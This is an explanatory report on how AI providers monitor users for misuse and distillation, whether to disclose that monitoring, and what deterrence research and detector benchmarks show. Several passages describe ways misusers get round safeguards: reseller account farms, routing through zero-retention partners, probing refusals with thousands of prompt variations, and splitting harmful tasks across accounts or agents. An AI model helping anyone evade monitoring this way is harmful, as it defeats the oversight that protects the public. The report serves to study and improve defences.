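# Disclosed and covert monitoring of AI users for misuse

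## How AI providers watch for misuse, and what it means to disclose it

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, inspect how people use those models. Software checks users' prompts and the models' outputs against the company's rules and passes some of them to employees for review. This is called usage monitoring, which means a provider's automatic or human inspection of prompts, outputs, account data or client software (the program on the user's own machine) to find breaches of its rules.

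Monitoring is disclosed if users can learn from the provider, before it affects them, that it exists, what data it uses and what it is for. Monitoring is covert if the provider does not reveal that it exists, or if it uses a kind of data the provider has not mentioned. A single system can include both disclosed and covert monitoring.

Providers watch for misuse, evasion and extraction. Misuse means breaking the provider's rules, such as by having a chatbot write an email in a bank's name to collect strangers' passwords. Evasion means getting round a ban, a regional restriction or a detector, such as when a banned user signs up again with a new address. Extraction, also known as a distillation attack, means collecting a model's outputs at scale, against the provider's terms, to train another model. For example, a small firm that wants its own homework tutor might run a script that asks another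 company's chatbot half a million maths questions, then train on the replies.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The complaint is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Much evasion and extraction goes through resellers, or proxies, which pass other people's requests to a model through accounts they control. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so customers there buy access from resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call a model.

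### From collection to enforcement

Monitoring starts with collecting data. Along with its content, each request comes with metadata such as an IP address, a time and an account linked to a payment method. Anthropic used request metadata and shared payment methods, among other signals, to trace extraction campaigns to particular companies.

Software on the user's machine can send the provider more than the conversation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it also sends Anthropic error reports and performance and usage statistics, which exclude code and file paths. Users can switch both off. Before fetching a web page, the assistant sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. This check has a separate switch and keeps running when a user turns off all "non-essential" traffic.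 Anthropic uses the statistics for reliability and the hostname check for safety, but nobody could learn these purposes by watching the network connection.

The next tool is the classifier, a program (now often a language model itself) that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. Anthropic uses versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to spot one type of violation, and runs several at once during a conversation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). To detect images of child sexual abuse, it compares digital fingerprints of uploads with databases of known material. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, classifiers grade harmful content by severity. Other algorithms then score the customer's pattern of use by how often such content appears, how severe it is, and whether the conduct looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts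 (efforts to talk a model out of its safeguards) raise the score.

The further layer is there because, when misuse is rare, false positives (legitimate users or requests wrongly flagged as misuse) far outnumber correct flags. Suppose one request in 10,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 good ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so a provider that banned customers on a single flag would mostly ban honest ones.

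Providers therefore gather evidence before they act, partly by linking requests and accounts to each other. In what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which reveals conduct that looks bad only in aggregate. Anthropic applied the method to its "computer use" feature, which lets Claude operate a computer, and had people review the suspect users before any enforcement. Investigators also look for infrastructure shared across accounts. For example, they traced one reseller's logins to proxy servers that a banned "account farm" had also used. Anthropic says it tries to attribute such clusters to an organisation instead of banning accounts singly, because banned accounts are soon replaced.

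Companies differ in how they use human review once an exchange is flagged. At Microsoft, another AI model checks it by default, and employees step in when that model's confidence is too low or automated review is unavailable. Some customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance.

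The consequences for the user then range from a pause to a police report. OpenAI describes a graded response for its GPT-5 model. It may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can also block one person within a customer's application, but only if the customer has attached a stable code, called a "safety identifier", to each end user. Under the rules for OpenAI's cybersecurity models, a customer that has not done so may have its whole organisation cut off temporarily, so a false positive can also block colleagues who never sent the suspicious request.

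Some measures change the response without restricting the user's account. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, to steer the reply. A provider can also reroute the request to a different model. If Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it.

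Referral to the authorities is the last step. OpenAI notifies police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Separately, and in much larger numbers, it reports child sexual abuse material, as US law requires. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026.

### What one conversation can show

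A violent threat can be visible in a single chat, because the user may simply state it. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, described a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. A reviewer in such a case may misjudge how serious the person is, but the words are there to read. (Not always: OpenAI notes that some risks of violence, too, emerge only over a long conversation or several.)

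A single prompt from an extraction campaign may show no sign of misuse. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in these campaigns, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. Thousands of office workers might write the same thing. The prompt becomes evidence of extraction only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

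Counting requests per account does not help much either. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Resellers make detection harder still by mixing extraction with the traffic of unrelated customers. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen separate customers, so a reviewer could not treat its history as the record of a single user.

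Much other misuse falls between these extremes. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like research on its own, but together they may point to a planned attack. Fraud can be even harder to detect. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played the supposed singles. Claude's instructions read like those of any companion app, and no individual exchange showed that the operator was charging people who believed they were writing to a human.

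### Zero data retention

Linking requests over time requires someone to store them. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Companies that handle health records or financial data ask for these contracts because their legal duties or promises to clients may forbid leaving copies with a supplier. Consumer plans do not include zero data retention.

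Monitoring continues under a zero data retention contract. Classifiers still examine each request as it passes and can block it, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states in a footnote that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. But the provider does not otherwise keep earlier prompts, so an investigator who receives an alert in May cannot reread April's prompts or compare them with another account's, and has little evidence to show that the alert was a false positive.

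A case from May 2026 shows how people exploit the gap. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways related to how it spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. But its developers also carelessly used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside that service, and investigators probably learned much of what they did from that activity. Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

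From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required conversations with its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had provided for no retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that cannot be detected from a single request, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in some circumstances, such as when an automatic system has raised a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

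Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, says it needs some context over time to detect risks. But OpenAI plans to offer customers an alternative to required data logs. In the system it previewed in August, automated tools would search for patterns in content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would learn an alert's category and severity but never see the text.

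Anthropic then moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which customers can keep activity logs in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of those logs, and alerts go to the customer's security team. In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec (2026) reported the public beta in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

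These designs restore the view across many requests, but they leave the customer to interpret the evidence. That works well if thieves have stolen a bank's credentials, since the bank wants to catch them and knows its own staff. But if the customer is itself the reseller, an alert would warn the people under suspicion. Much then depends on whom the provider accepts as a customer.

### Six things a provider can disclose or hide

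A provider can tell users or keep from them at least six separate things about its monitoring, so asking whether it "discloses its monitoring" is too coarse.

1. That it monitors at all. OpenAI states publicly that automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave.
2. What data it takes. Anthropic specifies that the web check in Claude Code sends a hostname and not the full address.
3. For what purpose. The same log can serve to fix faults, train models or hunt for resellers. Anthropic ties its 30-day retention to safety work and says it does not train on business data without permission.
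4. By which detection rule. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers that restrictions follow once suspicious activity passes "certain thresholds", and gives no figures.
5. With what consequences. The delays, warnings and blocks that OpenAI lists for GPT-5 are an example of openness here.
6. Whether it has flagged this particular user. Telling a user that a safeguard has acted on their request or account is individual notice. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. OpenAI shows a notice when it runs an extra check on some biology and cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that the notice alone does not mean it has found a violation.

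A company can disclose some parts of its monitoring and hide others. Suppose a company called Heron sells a translation app. On its privacy page, Heron discloses that it scans texts for fraud, keeps them for 30 days and closes the accounts of fraudsters. It does not disclose that forty near-identical letters within an hour trigger a flag, that it collects a list of each user's installed keyboards to find customers in countries where it does not trade, or that it moves flagged accounts to a cheaper, less accurate model. Maria, a wedding planner, is flagged after translating forty invitations one afternoon. Her translations are poor for a week, and she assumes that the app has got worse.

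Heron could truthfully say that it discloses its monitoring, but it is keeping three quite different secrets. A good argument for keeping one of them may not justify keeping the others.

The keyboard check is covert monitoring. Maria does not know about it, so she cannot object to it, avoid it or choose a competitor because of it. In Heron's defence, a signal from the user's own machine is easy to fake, and a reseller who knew of the check would change the keyboard list. The hidden marker in Claude Code raises the same kind of dispute.

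The forty-letter limit is a secret detection rule, which means that the exact signal or threshold that triggers a flag is kept secret although the monitoring itself is disclosed. Maria knows that Heron scans her texts, so she has lost much less than she would under covert monitoring. Publishing the limit would let a fraudster avoid a flag by stopping at thirty-nine. A patient opponent can still find what triggers a rule by trial and error, though an ordinary swindler may not bother. One AI developer sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for drawing out its reasoning, then built a larger extraction campaign on the few that worked.

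Moving Maria to the worse model is a hidden intervention, a change to a flagged user's service made without telling that user. It would be one even if Heron published its rule and every item of data it collected. The argument for hiding the change is that a visible refusal helps an attacker find a way around it. The developers of the biology platform built a mechanism that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. But hiding the change also prevents users like Maria from contesting a false positive. Microsoft usually lets customers explain or correct flagged conduct, and OpenAI accepts appeals, but customers can use these options only if they know that something has happened. In 2025 Anthropic announced in general terms that it can add instructions to Claude's prompt. Users can learn from such an announcement that an intervention could happen to them, but not whether it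 has. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model centered on interventions of this sort.

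## Models and field trials of secret and announced enforcement

Monitoring can reduce misuse by detection or by deterrence. A provider detects misuse when it finds a breach, and it can then block the request or ban the account. It deters misuse when someone considering a breach decides that the risk and the penalty are too high. Detection works at least as well when users do not know about the monitoring, whereas deterrence depends on what users believe about it, whether or not they are right.

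Fully covert monitoring therefore cannot deter people, though it can catch them. Heron, the invented translation company with the hidden keyboard check, might find hundreds of customers in countries where it does not trade, but a check they had never heard of would not have kept any of them away. The check would begin to deter people if Heron banned so many that the reason leaked out, but it would then no longer be covert.

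The difference also affects how to interpret a provider's ban count, because a high number may mean that detection is good or that deterrence is poor. If a company announced its monitoring and half the misusers left, its ban count would probably fall.

### When to say where the checks are

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, treated police who cannot watch every road and teachers who cannot test every topic as facing the same problem, and asked whether they should announce where they will check. The answer depends on how hard the desired behaviour is. Pupils who find learning hard will not study a whole syllabus for the small chance that any one topic comes up, so the teacher does better to announce what the test will cover, but more able pupils learn more if it could cover anything.

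This example applies the idea to an AI service, using invented numbers. Suppose a misuser gains 1 from a breach and loses 4 if the provider catches them. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which cancels the gain, and we assume people then abstain. Suppose also that misuse attempts are spread evenly across the provider's traffic, that checks always recognise a breach, and that misusers cannot move from one part of the traffic to another.

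If the provider can check 10% of its traffic and spreads the checks evenly, the expected loss is only 0.4 and every misuser goes ahead. Instead, it could announce that it will check 25% of requests in 40% of its traffic, for example in all requests about biology and network security. This takes the same number of checks, since 25% of 40% is 10%. Misuse stops in that 40% of traffic and continues in the rest.

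If the provider can check 30% of traffic, it does better not to announce where it checks. Spreading the checks evenly gives misusers an expected loss of 1.2 everywhere, which deters all of them, whereas confining the checks to an announced 40% would leave misusers free in the other 60%. But the even spread deters misuse only if users know the rate of checking. If the provider hides the monitoring altogether, it still catches 30% of the misuse but doesn't deter any.

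| Checks available | Policy | Attempted misuse that goes ahead | Attempted misuse detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of traffic | Even spread, rate known | 100% | 10% |
| 10% of traffic | 25% rate announced for 40% of traffic | 60% | 0% |
| 30% of traffic | Even spread, rate known | 0% | 0% |
| 30% of traffic | Even spread, monitoring hidden | 100% | 30% |

Misusers differ in how much they gain from misuse. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) worked out the best policy for a population whose gains vary. The police divide people into groups and decide how closely to watch each group, within a fixed budget of checks. A person who gains x from an offence commits it if x > pT, where p is the chance that the police are watching and T is the penalty. If F(pT) is the share of a group whose gain is at most pT, the share who offend is 1 − F(pT).

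The police never need to divide people into more than two groups. If each extra check deters fewer people than the one before, the police should check everyone equally. If checks deter few people until they reach some threshold, the police can deter more people by checking one group enough to pass the threshold and checking the other less. In the economists' example, 50 of 100 citizens would offend unless they were certain of being caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police check people at random, all 50 offend. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen, who make up half the population, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes offend.

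In the same analysis, Eeckhout and colleagues showed that Lazear's policy, under which the authority announces checks in some places and leaves the others unchecked, is usually too extreme. Suppose that half the misusers in the example above gain only 0.3 from a breach. A 7.5% check rate deters them, since 0.075 × 4 = 0.3. With enough checks for 10% of traffic, an even spread now stops half of all misuse, while announcing a 25% rate on two-fifths of traffic and checking nothing elsewhere stops only 40%. The best policy is to check one-seventh of traffic at a 25% rate and the rest at 7.5%, which uses all the available checks and stops about 57% of misuse. For an AI provider, this suggests checking all traffic at some known rate and announcing a higher rate for the most tempting uses.

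All these results assume that people know how closely the authority is watching them. Some criminologists have instead explained crackdowns as a bluff, in which a show of force leads people to overestimate the risk afterwards. As Eeckhout and colleagues note, Lawrence Sherman recommended following well-publicised crackdowns with secret "backdowns", and warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. An AI provider could also bluff by exaggerating its monitoring. This might fool an occasional misuser, but a reseller with thousands of accounts can estimate the real risk by counting how many stay open.

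### Publishing the detection rule

Announcing how often checks take place is different from publishing what triggers a flag. The theory of strategic classification covers the second case, in which people know the rule and change their behaviour to pass. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for sorting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes the features it is based on if a better verdict is worth the effort or expense. The Jury wants a rule that still gives correct verdicts after everyone has adapted.

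Heron, for example, has a secret limit of forty near-identical letters an hour. Suppose fraudsters normally send at least forty, and cutting more than ten would make the fraud unprofitable. Heron can expect them to try to stay just under a published limit, so it can publish a limit of thirty instead. A fraudster who cuts ten letters will still reach it. But an honest user with thirty-five wedding invitations must then spread them over two hours or be flagged.

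The adjustment is easy when a rule counts only one number, but it can be very hard when a rule combines many signals that differ in how hard they are to fake. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. This holds even if the Jury already knows the correct verdict on everybody. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it.

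A provider could try to avoid the problem by disclosing only part of the rule. Heron could say truthfully that its limit is between thirty and sixty letters. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies this situation, in which people have beliefs about several possible rules and the company chooses how far to narrow down the possibilities. Choosing the best partial disclosure is also NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form. But these proofs concern the worst cases, and a provider needs only a rule that works reasonably well. The proofs do not justify secrecy, but they do show that publishing a complicated rule and then correcting for its effects is not a simple alternative to it.

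A rule can stay secret for a long time if people have little reason to look for it. Officials in a suburb of Prague sent speeding tickets only to drivers going at least 14 km/h over the limit. They never announced this threshold, and drivers did not cluster just below it.

Cryptographers assume that the way a cipher works will eventually become known. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military codes, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and its owners can easily replace it. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests asking how much of a monitoring system would still work if a full description of it leaked.

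Random checks still work after the provider publishes their rate and method, because a misuser cannot tell which requests it will check. Linking accounts through a shared payment method remains partly effective once disclosed, because a reseller who knows about it must still find thousands of separate ways to pay. Heron's keyboard check does not work once disclosed, because the list it relies on is easy to fake.

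The analogy between detectors and ciphers is limited. An attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess at a good cipher's key, but learns a little about a detector whenever it visibly blocks one request and lets another through. Attackers can therefore gradually work out secret thresholds, and a provider has to keep changing them. Kerckhoffs's principle also does not require publishing a design. A provider can build a system that would survive publication and still keep the details private to slow opponents down.

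These ideas apply to different parts of monitoring. The economic models apply to whether monitoring exists, how intense it is and what the penalties are, because keeping these secret loses their deterrent effect. Strategic classification applies to the exact detection rule, which people can exploit once they know it. Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the choice of data, and supports using signals that are hard to fake.

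### Announced programmes with hidden checks

New Zealand's police began using speed cameras in late 1993. They parked the camera vehicles in full view inside signposted zones, mostly on stretches with a record of speed-related crashes. Drivers slowed down for the camera and sped up again after it. In mid-1997, police in one of the country's four regions began hiding their cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit. The rest of the country kept visible cameras and served as the comparison.

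Keall, Povey and Frith (2001), in *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme*, evaluated the first year. Visible cameras affected speeds and crashes mainly inside the signposted zones. With hidden cameras, speeds, crashes and casualties fell on 100 km/h roads generally, relative to the rest of the country. *Bringing Down the Road Toll* (2002), the Controller and Auditor-General's review of the camera programme, reported that over about two years the crash rate on these roads fell by 11% and casualties by 19%. Fast drivers slowed down the most. Average speed fell by 1.3 km/h, while the speed that the fastest 15% of drivers exceed fell by 4.3 km/h.

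Officials publicised the hidden-camera programme before it started, so drivers knew there might be a camera even though they could not see one. Keall and colleagues credit the results to the hidden cameras "and related publicity" together. The trial tested disclosed monitoring with secret locations, so it provides no evidence for cameras that drivers have not been told about.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of hiding the cameras. Camera tickets rose fourfold, as expected when drivers no longer see a camera in time to brake, and the extra tickets may also have slowed drivers down. Because there was only one trial region, a local cause could explain part of the difference.

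Other comparisons of hidden and visible cameras disagree. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* describes a 2016 analysis of hidden mobile cameras in the Australian state of Victoria and visible ones in Queensland and Ireland. Crashes decreased in all three places as camera use increased, so the amount of enforcement may matter more than whether drivers can see it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hidden Cameras Make Safer Drivers* describes an experiment that favoured hidden cameras, in which researchers at Haifa University put 58 drivers in a simulator with either hidden or visible cameras. Drivers could lose part of their payment for speeding and earn a bonus for finishing quickly. The researchers concluded that visible cameras may not be the best way to reduce speeding, although losing a small amount of money in a simulator is a poor substitute for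 a real fine.

In 2000 the New Zealand government rejected a proposal to extend the trial nationwide, although an independent review had estimated that hidden cameras on open roads across the country would prevent about 30 deaths and 570 injuries a year. In 2004, after an advertising campaign, the police removed the signs at camera sites but promised that the cameras would not be "hidden or covert" (New Zealand Police, 2004). The country's transport agency, NZTA, now puts up signs for fixed cameras but not for mobile ones, saying that research shows a mix of signed and unsigned cameras is safer than either alone.

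Public information did not guarantee that drivers knew the risk. The Controller and Auditor-General cites a 2000 survey of 1,645 New Zealanders in which 41% thought a speeding driver had only a small risk of getting caught. That share had not changed for years, though the police were sending out hundreds of thousands of camera tickets a year. AI providers that rely on a sentence in a privacy policy to deter misuse could easily leave an even larger share of users thinking the risk is small.

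Hidden car trackers are another example of a programme that people know about without knowing its targets. LoJack is a small radio transmitter concealed inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one, so a thief who has heard of LoJack cannot tell which cars to avoid.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied the spread of LoJack car transmitters through American cities from 1986. Car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while other crimes changed little. A general improvement in policing would probably have reduced those crimes too. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark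 and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though other causes may have contributed to these raw figures. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three transmitters in central cities prevented one theft a year.

The transmitters had such an effect even though only about 2% of a city's cars carried one five years after LoJack arrived. Someone who stole a single car therefore ran a small risk, but a workshop that strips 100 stolen cars a year for parts has an 87% chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>), and the transmitter's signal then leads the police to the whole business. Police in Los Angeles broke up 53 such workshops this way.

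The strongest experimental evidence for varying where checks take place comes from the Indian state of Rajasthan. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* describes a randomised trial in which some police stations moved their drink-driving checkpoints among three locations and others kept them at the best one. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned about the checkpoints and adapted.

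### Announced places and personal warnings

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced on the radio, in newspapers and online that they would monitor a particular stretch of motorway during a particular six-hour period. They did not give the exact spot or the direction of travel, and they usually hid the radar. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed records from 2000 to 2003 covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The police set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated the locations almost mechanically, so announced and unannounced periods are reasonably comparable.

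An announcement raised the chance of monitoring on the A10 motorway from 0.8% to 20%, but speeding changed much less. Depending on the statistical model, the share of drivers who were speeding fell by 5% to 15.5% on the A10 and by 8% to 18.7% on the A14, so at least four in five speeding drivers continued to speed. On a third, shorter road the estimates ranged from 1.9% to 8.6%, and those that allowed for factors such as traffic and holidays were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

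Detection remained useful despite the announcements. Police watched announced stretches so much more closely that, on the A10, they expected to issue about five tickets per thousand cars there, compared with about 0.3 per thousand otherwise. The economists estimated that the money needed to process 10,000 more tickets would deter roughly 4,000 drivers from speeding.

Drivers could do little to avoid an announced check except slow down. The alternative country roads had traffic lights and lower speed limits, and there was no point in waiting for the six-hour window to end when slowing by 20 km/h added about three minutes to the trip. The economists stress that crackdowns work only if offenders cannot easily move to an unwatched group, as when the groups are defined by eye colour, which people cannot change.

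When the LoJack tracking device came to Mexico, an exclusive agreement limited it to certain new Ford models in four states, and Ford's distributors advertised which ones, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compares insurers' theft reports from before and after the device arrived, allowing for existing trends in each state. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so displacement offset roughly a fifth of the reduction. Thefts of other models did not clearly rise.

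The advertised version of the device prevented far more theft than it displaced, but it protected only the owners of the advertised cars and made others less safe. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had the device, so it protected everyone in the area, and the owners who paid for it received less than 10% of the total benefit.

A letter to a named person is a more direct warning than a public announcement. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers in Minnesota received letters saying that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod compared them with a control group that received no letter. People with low and middle incomes increased their tax payments relative to the control group. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade,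 such as the self-employed and farmers.

Among people with high incomes, reported income instead fell sharply relative to the control group's. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), the same economists suggest that these people treat an audit as a negotiation. A wealthy taxpayer who expects an audit might report a low figure to leave room to concede. The economists offered this explanation after seeing the results, but a professional reseller might also use a warning to prepare.

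The letters resemble a provider's warning emails, but Minnesota's taxpayers learned of the examination before they had filed anything. An AI provider normally gives individual notice after a flag. By then the misuser may already have some of what they wanted, and they learn from the notice that something revealed the misuse.

### What carries over to AI services

None of these trials involved an AI service. The economic models apply best to human review, which is scarce like police time. Classifiers can examine every request at little expense, but reviewers can study only a few. The Belgian police had a similar problem because their radars could detect more speeding drivers than their budget allowed them to ticket. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that such a limit makes announced crackdowns worthwhile in more situations, because closely watched groups commit few offences and so use up few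 tickets.

That proof assumes that monitoring honest people uses no resources. The assumption is nearly true of radar, which seldom flags a car that isn't speeding, but it is false for AI monitoring, where false positives can outnumber correct flags a hundred to one and each may need a reviewer's attention. The amount of attention needed depends on how accurate detectors are in laboratory tests.

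Announcing closer checks on a subject, such as biology or network security, also seems to partly meet the eye-colour condition. Someone who wants help modifying a virus cannot get it by asking about a different subject, but they can disguise the request or ask another company's model.

The threat of a ban may deter an ordinary customer, who could lose saved work and perhaps an employer's trust. It matters much less to a reseller with thousands of fraudulent accounts. In the worked example, the penalty was four times the gain. If the only penalty is the price of another account, and that price is half the gain, deterrence would require a detection rate of 200%, which is impossible. Even certain detection will not deter someone who makes a profit larger than the penalty before being caught.

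A provider has to act against such people before their profit accumulates. Suppose an account costs 5 to open and earns 1 a day. Such accounts are profitable only if they last more than five days on average, so the provider can make the business unprofitable by finding them faster or making them more expensive to open. A secret detection rule may help by leaving the reseller unsure what to fix, while a public warning adds little.

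AI companies also have weaker penalties to use against offenders abroad than police have against drivers. Police can impose fines and take away licences. When Victoria introduced its camera programme in 1989, along with penalty points that can lead to repeat offenders losing their licences, the share of drivers exceeding the limit by more than 10 km/h fell from 15% to under 2%. The Controller and Auditor-General cites research suggesting that the points strengthened the programme. An American AI company has no comparable power over a competitor in China. Without help from the courts or the government there, it can do little beyond closing accounts.

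LoJack is a more encouraging comparison for extraction because extraction, like stripping cars, depends on volume. If a company runs hundreds of coordinated accounts, an investigator has hundreds of chances to find one that can lead to the others. But a LoJack signal proves that a particular car is stolen, whereas a single extraction prompt may look like ordinary office work. Random checks on single requests would therefore achieve little. Random investigations of whole accounts, including their histories and payment details, are closer to what made LoJack effective.

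Misusers of AI can also learn faster than drivers, because a script can try thousands of variations on a prompt overnight, while a driver in Rajasthan discovers one checkpoint at a time. This makes rotating checks more valuable for AI services than for traffic police.

The most serious obstacle to applying the results on announced checks to AI is that misusers can switch to a rival provider. About a fifth of the car thefts prevented in Mexico moved elsewhere, but those thieves probably served buyers who wanted parts for particular car models. A misuser who can use any capable AI model can change provider in minutes or download a model that no company monitors, so the displaced share could be much larger. The provider that drove the misuse away would still see it as a success.

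A group of providers could reduce this problem by announcing that they all run some checks whose details are secret. Misusers would then be unable to tell which company was safe to use, much as American thieves could not tell which cars were safe to steal. The benefit would be smaller than LoJack's because the arrangement would not cover downloadable models.

The trials also provide little evidence about honest users. Law-abiding drivers can ignore the cameras because a speed limit is clear, but the line between permitted research and a forbidden request is less so. An announcement that deters misusers may therefore also deter a doctor or a security researcher with a legitimate question, an effect examined in the studies on self-censorship. In New Zealand, public attitudes changed at first in response to the hidden cameras and later largely reverted, but those drivers had a clear rule to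 follow.

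## Laboratory tests of misuse and extraction detectors

Researchers test detectors by mixing known misuse into ordinary requests and counting what each detector flags. The detection rate is the share of misuse it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate use it flags. Most detectors produce a score, so operators can raise or lower both rates together by changing the score needed to flag a request. Many papers therefore report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

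### Judging one request or following a user

The simplest monitors judge one exchange at a time. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one such classifier more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but it increased computing costs by 50%. To reduce the cost, Anthropic used a lighter classifier to screen every exchange and pass only those it flagged to a more accurate one. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the lighter classifier can produce more false positives without annoying users.

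A monitor of this kind has little evidence of misuse when someone spreads a harmful task over requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with questions that safety-trained models refuse, weak models get wrong and capable models can answer. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. They then tested whether a classifier could tell fragments of these dangerous questions from fragments of questions that AI models answer freely.

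Scoring one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the fragments, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the test data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, under conditions that favoured the defender.

The researchers' alternative keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. In simulated histories of 10 to 400 prompts, this raised the retrained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so a user's history seems to help mainly when a capable model reads it. The method adds little overhead, since the provider stores a few prompts per user and makes one extra model call. Brown and colleagues compared the monitors across a range of thresholds and did not choose a single false-positive rate.

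Monitoring each account separately does not help much against someone who uses several. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that links requests from different accounts. It scores each request, converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and groups it with similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious parts together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

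The researchers hid 50 hacking tasks, each divided among several AI agents, in ordinary coding and web-chat sessions. For comparison, they used a standard monitor that ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and checked one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it.

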